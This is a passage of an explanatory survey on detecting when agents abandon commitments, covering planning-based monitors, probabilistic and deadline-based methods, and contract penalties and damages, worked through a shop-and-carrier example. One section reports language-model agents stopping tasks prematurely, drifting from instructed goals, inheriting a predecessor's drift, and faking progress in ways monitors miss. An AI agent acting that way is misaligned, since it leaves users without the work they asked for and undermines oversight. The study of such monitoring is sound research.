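A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a description of the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. For example, the driver can load the crates only if the van and the crates are both at the depot, and afterwards the crates are in the van. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. An optimal plan has the fewest actions.

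Pereira and colleagues make the antecedent part of the initial state and the consequent the goal, so monitoring starts once the commitment is detached. In the carrier's initial state, the shop has paid and the van and crates are at the depot. If the ten crates count as one load, the optimal plan has three actions: load the crates, drive to the shop and unload. The whole problem has five parts:

CA = ⟨Ξ, C, I, O, θ⟩

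Ξ describes the possible facts and actions, C is the commitment, I is the initial state, O is the trace, and θ is the tolerance threshold, the share of unhelpful steps that the creditor accepts. The problem is to decide whether the trace deviates from an optimal plan by more than θ. The creditor sees every action from the start but doesn't know which plan the debtor intends to follow. The actions have an order but no duration, so the model can't represent the 17:00 deadline, and the goal is only that the crates are in the shop.

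### Landmarks and distance estimates

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If vans are the only transport in the model, then to reach the shop, the crates must at some point be in a van that is at the shop. This landmark combines two facts with "and". Other landmarks combine facts with "or". For example, if the carrier has two vans, the crates must at some point be in one or the other.

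*ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for testing language models, notes that checking whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Practical methods therefore find only some of the landmarks. The method Pereira and colleagues use can also put them in the wrong order, although this didn't affect detection in their tests.

The software uses landmarks to predict what a debtor might do next. If a landmark is already true, the software predicts the actions that have it as a precondition. If a landmark is one action away, the software predicts the actions that would make it true. For example, once the crates are in the van at the depot, the landmark "the crates are in the van and the van is at the shop" is one action away, so the software predicts the drive to the shop.

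It also estimates how many actions remain until the goal. Calculating the exact number would mean solving a new planning problem after every step, so the software uses a quick approximation, called a heuristic. For the short distances to landmarks, it uses the max heuristic:

h(s, G) = the largest h(s, g) for any fact g in G

h(s, g) = 0 if g is true in state s; otherwise 1 + the smallest h(s, pre(a)) for any action a that makes g true

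Here pre(a) stands for the preconditions of a. This heuristic never overestimates, but it can be far too low. If the driver has to load and unload the ten crates separately, the delivery takes 21 actions: ten to load, one to drive and ten to unload. The max heuristic gives 2, because it considers only the hardest single fact and treats loading and driving as if they could happen at the same time. The sum heuristic adds up the costs and gives 30, because it counts the drive once for each crate. The 2020 article lists the sum heuristic among those that never overestimate, but this example shows that it can. An earlier version of the work, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's *A Plan Optimality Monitoring Approach to Detect Commitment Abandonment*, classifies it correctly.

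A step counts as unhelpful only if the software did not predict it and the estimated distance to the goal rose:

oᵢ ∉ predicted actions and h(sᵢ) > h(sᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the driver loads the crates and then unloads them at the depot. Unloading is unhelpful because the software had predicted that the driver would drive to the shop next, and because it raises the distance to the goal from two actions to three.

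Steps that repair an earlier mistake don't count toward abandonment. In one of the article's examples, a truck has to fetch a box and take it to an airport so that a plane can fly it to another city. The optimal plan has eight actions. In a run of twelve, the truck loads the box, unloads it, drives off without it, comes back and reloads it. The estimated distance to the goal rises only when the truck unloads the box and drives away. The return trip and the reloading are also extra work, but they bring the goal closer.

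### How much deviation the creditor accepts

The software also checks whether the goal is still reachable. Some facts, such as a pane of old glass being unbroken, are true at the start and can never become true again once an action has made them false. If every plan depends on such a fact and it is no longer true, the software reports abandonment regardless of θ. It does so because the goal has become impossible, even if the debtor hasn't abandoned it in the ordinary sense. The published pseudocode for this check is wrong as printed, because it would report every commitment as abandoned in a domain without any facts of this kind. It tests whether a set of facts is contained in the current state, and an empty set always is.

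If the goal is still reachable, the verdict depends on the number of unhelpful steps U and the number of observed steps |O|. The debtor has abandoned the commitment if

U > θ × |O|

Pereira and colleagues describe θ as the creditor's patience with a debtor that is also working on other goals. In their earlier version, they assume that the debtor agrees to a certain quality of execution when it accepts the commitment. That would make θ a term of the deal, which is fairer to the debtor because a carrier that doesn't know how patient the shop is can't tell how many detours it may make.

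The article illustrates the rule with a truck and a plane that have made commitments to each other. The truck has committed to take a box from airport A1 to location L1, and the plane, as creditor, sets θ at 0. The truck loads the box, then drives to L4, L2 and finally L1. Two of these four steps, the drives to L4 and L2, are unhelpful. Since 2 is more than 0 × 4, the truck has abandoned its commitment under the rule, even though it has just arrived at L1 and only has to unload. If the plane had set θ to at least 0.5, the truck would not have counted as abandoning its commitment.

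The plane has committed to take one box to airport A3 and another to A4, and the truck sets θ at 0.3. After loading both boxes at A1, the plane flies to A2 and back for no apparent reason before making its deliveries. Two of its nine actions are unhelpful, which is below the limit of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the plane is still committed.

Pereira and colleagues apply the rule to the plane's complete run, but a creditor that wants an early warning has to apply it after every action. The following table does this using the article's classification of the steps, though the calculation is not from the article.

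| Actions so far | Latest action | Unhelpful so far | Limit at θ = 0.3 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fly from A2 to A1 | 0 | 0.3 | Committed |
| 2 | Load one box | 0 | 0.6 | Committed |
| 3 | Load the other box | 0 | 0.9 | Committed |
| 4 | Fly from A1 to A2 | 1 | 1.2 | Committed |
| 5 | Fly from A2 to A1 | 2 | 1.5 | Abandoned |
| 6 | Fly from A1 to A3 | 2 | 1.8 | Abandoned |
| 7 | Unload a box at A3 | 2 | 2.1 | Committed |
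| 8 | Fly from A3 to A4 | 2 | 2.4 | Committed |
| 9 | Unload a box at A4 | 2 | 2.7 | Committed |

The verdict is "abandoned" after five and six actions, and "committed" again after seven. A truck that acted on the verdict after the fifth action might have hired a second plane, even though the first one delivered a box two actions later. Such a reversal can't happen when θ is 0, because the number of unhelpful steps never falls.

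The rule is strictest at the start. At θ = 0.3, a debtor whose first action is unhelpful immediately counts as having abandoned its commitment, because its fraction of unhelpful actions is 1. But a debtor that has taken twenty helpful steps can then take eight unhelpful ones in a row, and only the ninth counts as abandonment. The longer a debtor works well before giving up, the longer the rule takes to detect it. A creditor could avoid both problems by waiting for a minimum number of actions and then counting only the most recent ones.

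### Tests in eight planning domains

Pereira and colleagues first tested how well the software finds unhelpful steps. They used eight standard planning domains, most of them about moving goods or people, with 15 to 30 problems each. They generated plans with existing planning programs and marked the unhelpful steps by hand. Precision is the share of the software's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases it detected.

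The results show why the rule has two conditions. In Driver-Log, where drivers and trucks deliver packages, predictions from landmarks alone had a precision of 19%. The distance estimate alone reached at most 64%, depending on the heuristic. With both conditions and the best-suited heuristic, precision and recall were 100%. The combination was not always better, although Pereira and colleagues conclude that it is better on every measure. In Satellite, one heuristic had an F1 score of 75% on its own and 57% when combined with landmarks.

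Abandonment detection was then tested on 30 problems per domain, ten for each value of θ. Some debtors ended up pursuing a different goal, and others reached the promised one.

| Domain | Task | Precision at θ = 0 / 5 / 10% | Recall at θ = 0 / 5 / 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver-Log | Deliver packages with drivers and trucks | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Easy-IPC-Grid | Carry keys through a grid to open locked cells | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
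| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Depots | Move and stack packages | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 80 |
| Ferry | Carry cars across, one at a time | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 / 80 |
| Zeno-Travel | Fly passengers at two speeds | 100 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| Satellite | Collect images and send them to the ground | 80 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 60 / 60 |
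| Sokoban | Push boxes through a walled grid | 83 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 60 |

The 2020 article gives thresholds of 0, 10 and 30% in its text but 0, 5 and 10% in its results table. The figures in the text are probably wrong, because the earlier version has the same results and gives 0, 5 and 10% in both places.

The software detected abandonment perfectly in three domains and almost never flagged a debtor wrongly. It missed the most abandonments in Satellite and Sokoban. In Satellite, the heuristics often did not show that the debtor was moving away from the goal. Higher thresholds make the creditor slower to conclude that a commitment has been abandoned and, as expected, they lowered recall in four domains.

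These numbers rest on few cases. Recall changes in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that only about five debtors per domain and threshold had abandoned their commitment. Pereira and colleagues also used the heuristic that had been best at finding unhelpful steps in each domain, and a creditor in a new domain wouldn't know which one to choose. Detection took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds on average, fast enough for most deliveries, but the results don't show how early in a run the software could have detected abandonment.

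### What the creditor needs to know

The method assumes that the creditor sees every action. The shop may know only the van's position, and a van standing at the depot looks the same whether the driver is loading the crates or unloading them. Pereira and colleagues suggest using a planning program to fill in missing actions, but point out that this would mean assuming the debtor took the most efficient steps between the actions the creditor saw. That is a serious problem here, because the creditor is trying to find out whether the debtor's steps are still sensible.

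The assumption that the creditor knows the goal is much safer, because the consequent of a commitment is public. Goal recognition is a more general problem, in which the observer has to choose among several possible goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that counts how many landmarks of each candidate goal the agent has already achieved. The shop only needs to determine whether the carrier is pursuing one particular goal. If the carrier isn't, however, the shop's method cannot identify what the carrier is doing instead.

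Equal action costs cause more trouble. Suppose the van leaves at 14:00 with the crates on board for a job three hours away. If the model treats each drive as one action, the van is two actions from the goal before it leaves (drive to the shop, unload) and still two when it reaches the job. The distance hasn't risen, so the software marks nothing.

The truck and the plane in the worked examples raise the same difficulty. If vehicles can travel directly between any two places, as the truck can within its city in the article's one-box example, none of the four detours increases the number of remaining actions. The detours are unhelpful under the article's formal definition because they belong to no optimal plan, but with exact distances the software's rule would miss them. The shop could avoid this by dividing each road into short stretches or by measuring distance in minutes. Pereira and colleagues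 mention heuristics that allow for different action costs as future work.

The method also doesn't model the debtor's other duties, so θ has to allow for them. Suppose the van carries the shop's crates and a café's, and goes to the café first. Loading the café's crates, driving to the café and unloading there don't help deliver the shop's crates. Under the formal definition, that makes three unhelpful actions out of six, so θ would have to be at least 0.5 to avoid flagging a carrier that delivers on time. The shop can't choose the right value without knowing about the café.

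The software's rule errs in the other direction. It never treats an action that leaves the distance unchanged as unhelpful, but it includes that action in the total. If the carrier gives up on the shop and spends the afternoon on local jobs for the café, the total grows and the share of unhelpful steps falls, so the carrier appears more and more committed.

Finally, a debtor that does nothing adds no actions to the list, so the verdict doesn't change. If the driver parks the van at 14:00 and goes home, the last verdict still holds at 17:00 and afterwards.

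### Debtors with several open jobs

Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, had earlier proposed a method that takes the debtor's other goals into account. Their patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), describes it in detail. They intended it for security software that would watch the person operating a chemical plant, infer what that person was trying to do and step in if the plan looked hostile. Without a way to recognise abandoned plans, such software would keep accumulating open plans and slow down. They rejected asking users whether they had given up, because not all users would answer honestly.

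The observer needs a plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal. From the library and the actions so far, the software works out the "pending set", all the actions that the agent could take next in any of its open plans. If the agent is still pursuing goal g, some of its actions should soon serve g. The probability that none of the actions from time s to time t does so is

∏ (1 − mᵢ / |PSᵢ|), for i from s to t

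where |PSᵢ| is the size of the pending set at time i and mᵢ is the number of actions in it that serve g. When this probability falls below a threshold that the user has chosen, the software concludes that the agent has abandoned g.

Suppose the carrier has three open jobs, for the shop, the café and a bakery, and each always has one possible next action. If the carrier chooses at random, the chance that its next action isn't for the shop is 2/3. The chance that five actions in a row aren't for the shop is 13%, and for six it is 9%. A shop with a threshold of 10% would conclude after six such actions that the carrier had given up on its job. With two open jobs it would take four actions, and with ten it would take 22. Geib and Goldman also point out that detection slows as the share of actions serving the goal shrinks.

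This method catches the carrier that spends its afternoon on the café's orders, which the distance rule misses. But it needs someone to write a plan library, whereas the method of Pereira and colleagues needs only a description of the possible actions. The shop would also have to know about the carrier's other customers. Geib and Goldman assume that the carrier is equally likely to choose any of its available next steps. But a carrier that has to be at the café by 14:00 and at the shop by 17:00 will do all the café's work first, and the shop may wrongly conclude that the carrier has abandoned the shop's order. Geib and Goldman make this assumption for convenience and note that the method doesn't depend on it, but better probabilities would require knowing the carrier's schedule.

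An exact treatment would take much more computation, because an agent with n open goals could abandon any combination of them after each action, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities to follow at every step. Geib and Goldman avoid this by assuming at first that the agent abandons nothing, and revising the assumption only when the agent's actions become too improbable under it. If several explanations fit the actions, the software calculates the probability that the agent has abandoned a goal by adding up the probabilities of the explanations in which it has and dividing by the total for all explanations.

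### Expectations with dates

PISAGOR, a software agent by Kafalı and Yolum (2016), compares the current state of the world with the state its user expected by that time, rather than judging individual steps. In their example, a contractor commits to refurbish Bob's house within 30 days if Bob pays within ten. Bob has paid, and he expects the house to be finished on day 25. If the contractor's commitment is still open on that day, PISAGOR alerts Bob, five days before the contractor could be in violation.

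The comparison uses an "as-good-as" relation. For a creditor, a fulfilled commitment is better than an active one, and an active one is better than a violated one. If the house is finished when Bob only expected the work to be under way, the current state is at least as good as the expected one, and PISAGOR gives no warning. PISAGOR compares the items one at a time, so a better-than-expected result for one commitment can't offset a problem with another.

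Unlike the step-based methods, PISAGOR tracks time. If the shop expects the van to have left by 15:45, the software can raise the alarm then, even though the driver is at home and has taken no observable steps. But it can't distinguish a carrier that is late from one that has given up. The warning also can't come before the time by which the creditor expects something to happen, so if the shop expects nothing before 17:00, it won't learn of the problem until then.

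The shop's expectation about when the carrier will leave is private, so a carrier that leaves at 15:50 has broken no promise. The shop could make this expectation less arbitrary by setting each landmark at the latest time that still allows delivery by the deadline. The trip takes an hour and the delivery is due at 17:00, so the van must leave by 16:00. If the shop sees no departure by then, it knows an hour before the deadline that the delivery will fail, unless another carrier or a van already nearby can help.

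### Language-model agents that stop or drift

Language-model agents have made the problem practical again, because people now give them long tasks and can read a complete log of their actions. Some of these agents stop before finishing the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and asked for its next instruction, without having written any code or run any experiment.

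A stop like this is easy to find once it has happened. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines "premature termination" as ending before the final output meets the task's requirements, and allows a language model to judge whether the output meets them. This definition is based on the outcome, so it also covers an agent that had good reason to stop.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) separates these cases for programming agents. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that uses its whole budget of 80 steps both fail, but only the first gives up too soon. The researchers identify the step at which the agent has enough evidence to know that something is blocking the task, and look at what it does afterwards. If a command fails once and works on the second attempt, the agent should carry on. If the test files are unreadable, it should keep its repair and report that it couldn't finish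 checking the repair. Applied to the carrier, this test would distinguish a driver who turns back at the first traffic jam from one who turns back at a landslide and phones the shop.

Giving an agent the option to ask for help can make it give up. In one case from *Drift-Bench* (2026), an agent's first query returned no results. When the agent couldn't ask the user for clarification, it moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. When it could, it gave up immediately without asking the user anything. This is a single pair of runs, so it shows only that the effect can occur.

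Other agents keep working, but on something else. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor for agents whose steps each look reasonable while the work as a whole departs from the task. Before the agent starts, a language model lists the "completion gaps", which are the things that have to be done and the evidence that would prove each one. These resemble landmarks but don't require a formal model of the domain. After each step, the language model describes what the agent did, and fixed formulas turn the description into three scores for whether the agent has stayed within its role, whether it is still pursuing the goal, and whether evidence supports its actions.

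One of these formulas addresses the weakness of a fixed share of steps. If uₜ is the deviation at step t, the monitor keeps a running average

cₜ = βcₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)uₜ

in which recent steps count for more than old ones. A long record of good work therefore doesn't protect an agent that has just gone off course.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs of office, finance and medical tasks. With the two larger of the three language models used for the descriptions, its F1 score for detecting drift was above 93% in every domain, and it correctly cleared at least 95.8% of the faithful runs. The best method that looked at single steps scored 73% on a related set of runs, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In many of these cases, however, the agent did more than its user had authorised, for example by reading extra files, which isn't abandonment.

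The monitor did much worse when an agent only appeared to make progress, for example by checking the same evidence again while leaving a required part undone. The median F1 score was 18%, and scores ranged from 0 to 98%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether a task is finished. In the finance and medical tasks, which mostly involve reading and reasoning, careful checking and pointless checking look alike. He and colleagues argue that no monitor can distinguish them using only the agent's visible actions. The shop can detect abandonment more easily because it can count crates.

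A language model that judges the steps can also make mistakes. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) therefore uses fixed algorithms to look for drift in a graph of the agent's actions. Its system checks each action after the agent has chosen it but before the agent carries it out, and a second component then offers advice. Few creditors can intervene this early, before the debtor departs from the commitment.

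In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined failed conversations and agent runs from five collections. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Only 5 to 11% of turns received a high rating, and on average the first of these came between 59 and 84% of the way through. If unhelpful steps are as rare in other settings, a creditor with θ at 10% would miss many failures, and it could not get a warning much before the halfway point at any threshold.

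Their own monitor learns from past runs whose outcomes are known, so nobody has to label individual steps. After each turn it estimates the probability of failure and decides whether to raise the alarm or wait. A setting called α, between 0 and 1, determines how much being right matters compared with being early, and the user can change it without retraining. Like θ, it reflects the user's patience, but it also accounts for the harm done by delay. A shop with a second carrier on call could choose a high α and wait for better evidence, while one that needs two hours to find a replacement would choose a low α. In the tests with a simple alarm rule, prediction accuracy reached 77% for agents using software tools and 95% for agents in a simulated household. The monitor predicts failure for any reason, so the shop couldn't tell from an alarm whether the carrier had given up or was stuck behind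 a landslide.

Researchers have also measured how firmly language models hold on to a goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio and found that all of them drifted further from their instructions in long runs that required them to adapt under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, the latest of them from 2025. The agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score at each step is

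GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none does. It depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes returns to 0, whereas under θ its old mistakes would still count.

Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or close to 0 for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with access to its full history. Several of them, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it across all the experiments. In a longer version of the test, some models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. A creditor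 that replaces a debtor and gives the replacement the old debtor's log may therefore pass on the abandonment too.

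## Penalties, compensation and replacing the debtor

A creditor that suspects its debtor has stopped working on a commitment can replace it or respond in other ways. For example, a shop waiting on a carrier can phone the carrier, remind it of the order, wait longer, claim compensation, impose a penalty, or trust the carrier less next time. These responses need different amounts of evidence.

| Response | What the shop needs to know | Cost if the shop is wrong |
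| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask where the crates are | Nothing; a doubt is enough | A phone call |
| Remind the carrier | Nothing; a doubt is enough | A phone call |
| Wait | That delivery is still likely, or that nobody else can do the job | The chance to find a substitute |
| Replace the carrier | Roughly how likely the carrier and a substitute are to deliver | The substitute's fee |
| Give the carrier fewer orders | That it has been unreliable, even if the shop can't prove it | A good supplier |
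| Claim compensation | That the carrier violated the commitment, and what the shop lost | A dispute |
| Impose a penalty | That the carrier violated a commitment to which a penalty applies | An innocent carrier pays |

A reminder helps only if the carrier has forgotten, but a question also helps in other cases because the carrier's reply is a dialectical commitment. The shop can hold the carrier to that reply even before 17:00. Silence is weaker evidence than a reply, since the driver may be on the road with a broken phone.

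The shop can lower its own trust in the carrier on weak evidence, because it doesn't owe the carrier another order. But if it posts a bad rating on the freight exchange, the carrier may lose other customers. That works like a penalty, so the shop should have the same proof it would need to impose one.

### When to replace the carrier

A simple rule for replacement follows from comparing what the shop can expect in each case. The rule and its numbers are an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let V be the value of having the crates by 17:00, q the chance that the carrier still delivers, s the chance that a substitute would, and r the extra cost of the substitute. Waiting is worth qV and replacing is worth sV − r, so the shop should replace the carrier when

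q < s − r/V

With V = 100, s = 0.9 and r = 30, the cut-off is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The shop should replace a carrier that has a 50% chance of delivering, even though it may well be on its way. Money the shop has already paid the carrier doesn't affect the calculation, because it is spent either way.

Suppose the van leaves the direct road at 14:30 and the shop estimates q at 0.5. The shop hires a substitute, and its expected result is 90 − 30 = 60. But the driver was only refuelling, and the true chance of delivery was 0.95. The expected result of waiting was therefore 95, so the false alarm cost the shop 35.

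A late alarm can cost more. If the driver has gone home and q is really 0.05, replacing the carrier at 14:00 is worth 60 and waiting is worth 5. By 15:30 fewer vans are free, and s may have fallen to 0.5. Replacing the carrier is then worth only 20, so the delay has cost the shop 40. After 16:00 no van can make the trip in time, and the loss reaches 55. The cut-off falls from 0.6 at 14:00 to 0.2 at 15:30, so as the deadline approaches, the shop needs to be surer that the carrier has failed before replacing it.

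The shop can use the same numbers to work out the value of phoning the carrier. Suppose that at 14:00 the carrier is equally likely to have given up or to be certain to deliver. Without more information, the shop should replace it, for an expected 60. If a call immediately reveals which is true, the shop waits in half of the cases and gets 100, and replaces the carrier in the other half and gets 60. The average is 80, so the call is worth 20. If the carrier doesn't answer until 15:30, when a substitute is worth only 20, the average falls to 60, so the shop gains nothing over replacing the carrier at 14:00 without calling.

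The rule assumes that the substitute replaces the first carrier. The shop could instead keep the first carrier and hire the second as a back-up. If the two succeed or fail independently, the back-up adds s(1 − q)V in expected value at a cost of r, so it is worth hiring when q is below 1 − r/(sV), or about 0.67. The back-up would be worth much less if the likely cause of failure would stop both vans, such as a landslide on the only road.

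Hiring a back-up doesn't release the first carrier from its commitment. If both vans arrive by 17:00, the first carrier has kept its commitment, and the shop has to pay for the back-up it didn't need. But if the shop tells the first carrier not to come, it has probably released that carrier.

### Why penalties should wait for a violation

The shop can justify replacing a carrier based on a probability of abandonment, because it is protecting its own business that afternoon at its own expense. A penalty takes something from the carrier, and the evidence for abandonment is rarely strong enough to justify that. Suppose carriers abandon 40 of 1,000 deliveries, and the shop's software detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 32 carriers that have given up and 48 that haven't. If the shop penalized every flagged carrier, 60% of the penalties would go to innocent carriers,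 even though the software classifies nearly 95% of all deliveries correctly. By contrast, the shop can prove a violation at 17:00 with only a clock, a count of the crates and a record of its payment.

Until 17:00, the carrier can still avoid a penalty for non-delivery by delivering. If the shop fines it at 14:30 and cannot fine it again, the carrier has less reason to send another van. Penalising suspicious steps also encourages carriers to appear to be making progress. It would punish a driver for a sensible detour but miss the driver with the tracker who means to turn back at the last junction.

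Even a penalty for a proven violation can have odd effects if it is the same for every shortfall. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) describes a simulation in which learning agents promise each other to cut methane emissions with an effort of 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent pays a fixed penalty whenever its effort is below the highest level it has promised:

penalty = c if actual effort < promised effort, otherwise 0

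For comparison, the design also includes agreements with c = 0, which bind nobody. Under the fixed penalty, an agent that promised an effort of 1 incurs the same penalty for an effort of 0.5 as for doing nothing. A carrier that promised ten crates but can find only nine therefore has no reason to deliver the nine. A penalty that grows with the shortfall would avoid this, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure the shortfall.

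### Contracts with a price for leaving

A penalty can be a punishment for breaking a promise, but it can also be a price that the debtor may choose to pay. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, analyse contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a sum fixed in advance. They introduced the idea in 1996 in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. Raising the penalty moves the contract from almost optional to almost binding, so the parties can choose how firmly they are committed.

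They argue that the parties should be allowed to exit because circumstances change after they sign. The carrier may get a much better job for the afternoon, or the shop may find somebody who will bring the crates for far less. A contract that listed every such event and what happens in each case would soon become unmanageable. Sometimes only one party can observe an event, and that party may lie about it. If the contract sets a penalty for leaving instead, each party can weigh a new opportunity against the penalty without having to prove that circumstances have changed.

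In one of their numerical cases, which fits the shop and the carrier, both learn of their best outside offer only after signing. The shop's alternative could cost anything from 0 to 100, and the carrier's alternative job could pay anything from 0 to 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. Without a contract, the shop expects to pay 50 and the carrier expects to earn 55. No fully binding price suits both, since the shop won't pay more than 50 and the carrier won't accept less than 55. They could instead agree on a price of 52.50, which the shop pays only if neither leaves.

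| | Shop | Carrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for leaving | 26.25 | 30 |
| Would leave if it ignored what the other might do | For an offer below 26.25 | For a job above 82.50 |
| Actually leaves | For an offer below 20.50 | For a job above 90.24 |
| Expected result without a contract | Pays 50 | Earns 55 |
| Expected result with this contract | Pays 44.94 | Earns 59.81 |

The carrier and the shop both do better with a contract that either can leave by paying a penalty, even at a price that neither would accept if the contract were binding. The carrier can leave for an especially good job, and the shop for an especially cheap offer, and the penalty compensates the other party.

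The second and third rows differ because each party hopes that the other will leave first. In this version of the contract, the two decide at the same time, and both pay if both leave. If the carrier leaves, it pays 30 for certain. But if the shop was going to leave anyway, the carrier would have been free without paying. Leaving therefore gains the carrier its better job only when the shop would have stayed. If p is the chance that the shop leaves, the carrier should leave only for a job that pays more than

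52.50 + 30/(1 − p)

The shop leaves for offers below 20.50, so p is 20.5% and the carrier's threshold is 90.24. The shop reasons the same way about the carrier, which leaves in about 18% of cases. At these thresholds, neither can do better by changing only its own.

This waiting keeps some bad contracts in force. Suppose the shop gets an offer of 23 and the carrier gets a job that pays 88. By leaving, the shop would pay 49.25 including its penalty, and the carrier would earn 58 after its penalty. Both would do better than at the contract price of 52.50. But neither offer crosses the threshold for leaving, so both stay and together give up a gain of 65.

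Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with exit penalties can do at least as well as binding ones if there is a limit to how good outside offers can be, because the parties can make the contract binding by setting the penalties so high that nobody leaves. If there is also some chance that one party's outside offer beats what the other expects from its own, then for any binding contract, some contract with exit penalties gives both parties a higher expected payoff.

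If the carrier must declare first whether it will leave, the shop can compare its own offer with the penalty without guessing what the carrier will do. But where nobody enforces an order, each party wants to declare last, because a party that sees the other leave can stay and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both parties send their decisions encrypted and exchange the keys only afterwards. They also suggest penalties that rise over time, which would discourage the carrier from leaving at 16:00, when the shop can no longer find anybody else.

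A fee for leaving a commitment could also reduce silent abandonment. If a carrier owes 100 in damages for non-delivery but only 30 for cancelling openly, a carrier that gives up at 14:00 saves 70 by phoning the shop, and the shop has time to find a substitute. If cancelling openly costs as much as failing silently, the carrier gains nothing by giving notice.

Durfee and Singh object that the creditor generally can't know how likely the debtor is to deliver, because it can't see the debtor's goals or the risks in its plans. In the numerical case, the shop can calculate that the carrier will leave 18% of the time only because Sandholm and Lesser assume that both parties know the odds of each other's outside offers. A real shop knows only that leaving costs the carrier 30, which is enough to keep a carrier whose best alternative pays 60, but not one that may be offered 200. The penalty therefore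 doesn't give the shop the q it needs to decide on a substitute. Durfee and Singh would instead have the debtor promise a probability of success.

### What the debtor owes after a violation

Compensation can itself be the subject of a commitment. In the standard notation, the carrier might add

C(carrier, shop, shop has paid by noon and the crates have not come by 17:00, carrier has paid damages by 17:00 the next day)

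A commitment to pay compensation is an ordinary conditional commitment whose antecedent is the violation of another commitment. The rental agency has such a commitment when it owes its customer $20 for each day without a replacement car. But the carrier can abandon its commitment to compensate the shop as easily as it abandoned the first. A third commitment to back up the second would only postpone the problem. At some point the shop needs someone with power over the carrier's money, such as a court or an exchange that holds a deposit.

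*Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments* (Letia and Groza, 2006) takes the rules for such cases from contract law. A breach normally creates a new commitment to pay damages. "Defeasible" means that a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it, so an authority can override the rule that ends the original commitment on breach and make the carrier deliver after all. Letia and Groza expect this to be rare, because contracts are mostly about profit, which usually makes money an acceptable substitute, and because forcing the carrier to perform would harm it more than necessary.

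Some of their rules protect a creditor earlier than the life cycle of Telang and colleagues does. If the shop has paid half the fee by 11:00 and tells the carrier, the carrier can no longer withdraw its offer, even though the antecedent isn't yet true. Other rules protect the debtor. The sooner a carrier gives notice that it won't deliver, the less it owes, so it benefits from phoning at 14:00. A neighbour who offers to fetch the crates for nothing and then forgets loses only the shop's trust, unless the shop relied on the offer and told the neighbour so.

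The amount of damages depends on which situation they are meant to restore. Groza (2013), in *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents*, sets out four ways to calculate them in a simulated market. To apply these to the ten crates, suppose that none arrive. The shop has paid the carrier 20 and a worker 10 to clear the storeroom. The crates would have been worth 100 if delivered by 17:00, and that morning another carrier had offered to do the job for 25.

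| Remedy | Situation it restores | Amount, including the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation damages | The carrier delivered | 100 |
| Opportunity-cost damages | The shop hired the best alternative, which delivered | 95 |
| Reliance damages | The shop never made a contract | 30 |
| Party-designed remedy | None; the parties fix the sum in advance | As agreed |

Sandholm and Lesser's exit penalties belong in the last row. Groza points out that the penalties also let sellers offer different deals, such as a high price with high damages or a low price with low damages.

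Damages can exceed the price of the contract. In one of Groza's examples, a producer buys three inputs for 5, 9 and 12 and has a buyer who will pay 34 for the product. If the supplier of the last input fails, the producer loses its profit of 8. A missing cheap part can stop production of a valuable product, so the loss may be far larger than the supplier could have foreseen. Groza therefore limits reliance damages to the contract price unless the victim had warned the supplier of the risk. Under that limit, the shop would get 20 instead of 30 if it had not told the carrier about the worker.

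Full compensation would give the shop little reason to look for a substitute. If the carrier were certain to pay the 100, the shop could wait until 17:00 even if it knew the driver had gone home. Contract law prevents this by requiring the victim to take reasonable steps to reduce the loss. In Groza's model, a victim that has found a substitute can claim only the difference in price. If the second carrier delivers on time for 30, the first carrier refunds the 20 the shop paid it and pays another 10 to cover the higher price. The first carrier then pays 30 in total instead of 100.

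### Agents that vanish after the task

Penalties and damages work only if the debtor has something to lose and is still around when they are imposed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a penalty a "soft" commitment device, because it changes the debtor's incentives but leaves it free to break its promise. A "hard" device removes that option, as when a general burns the boats so that the army can't retreat.

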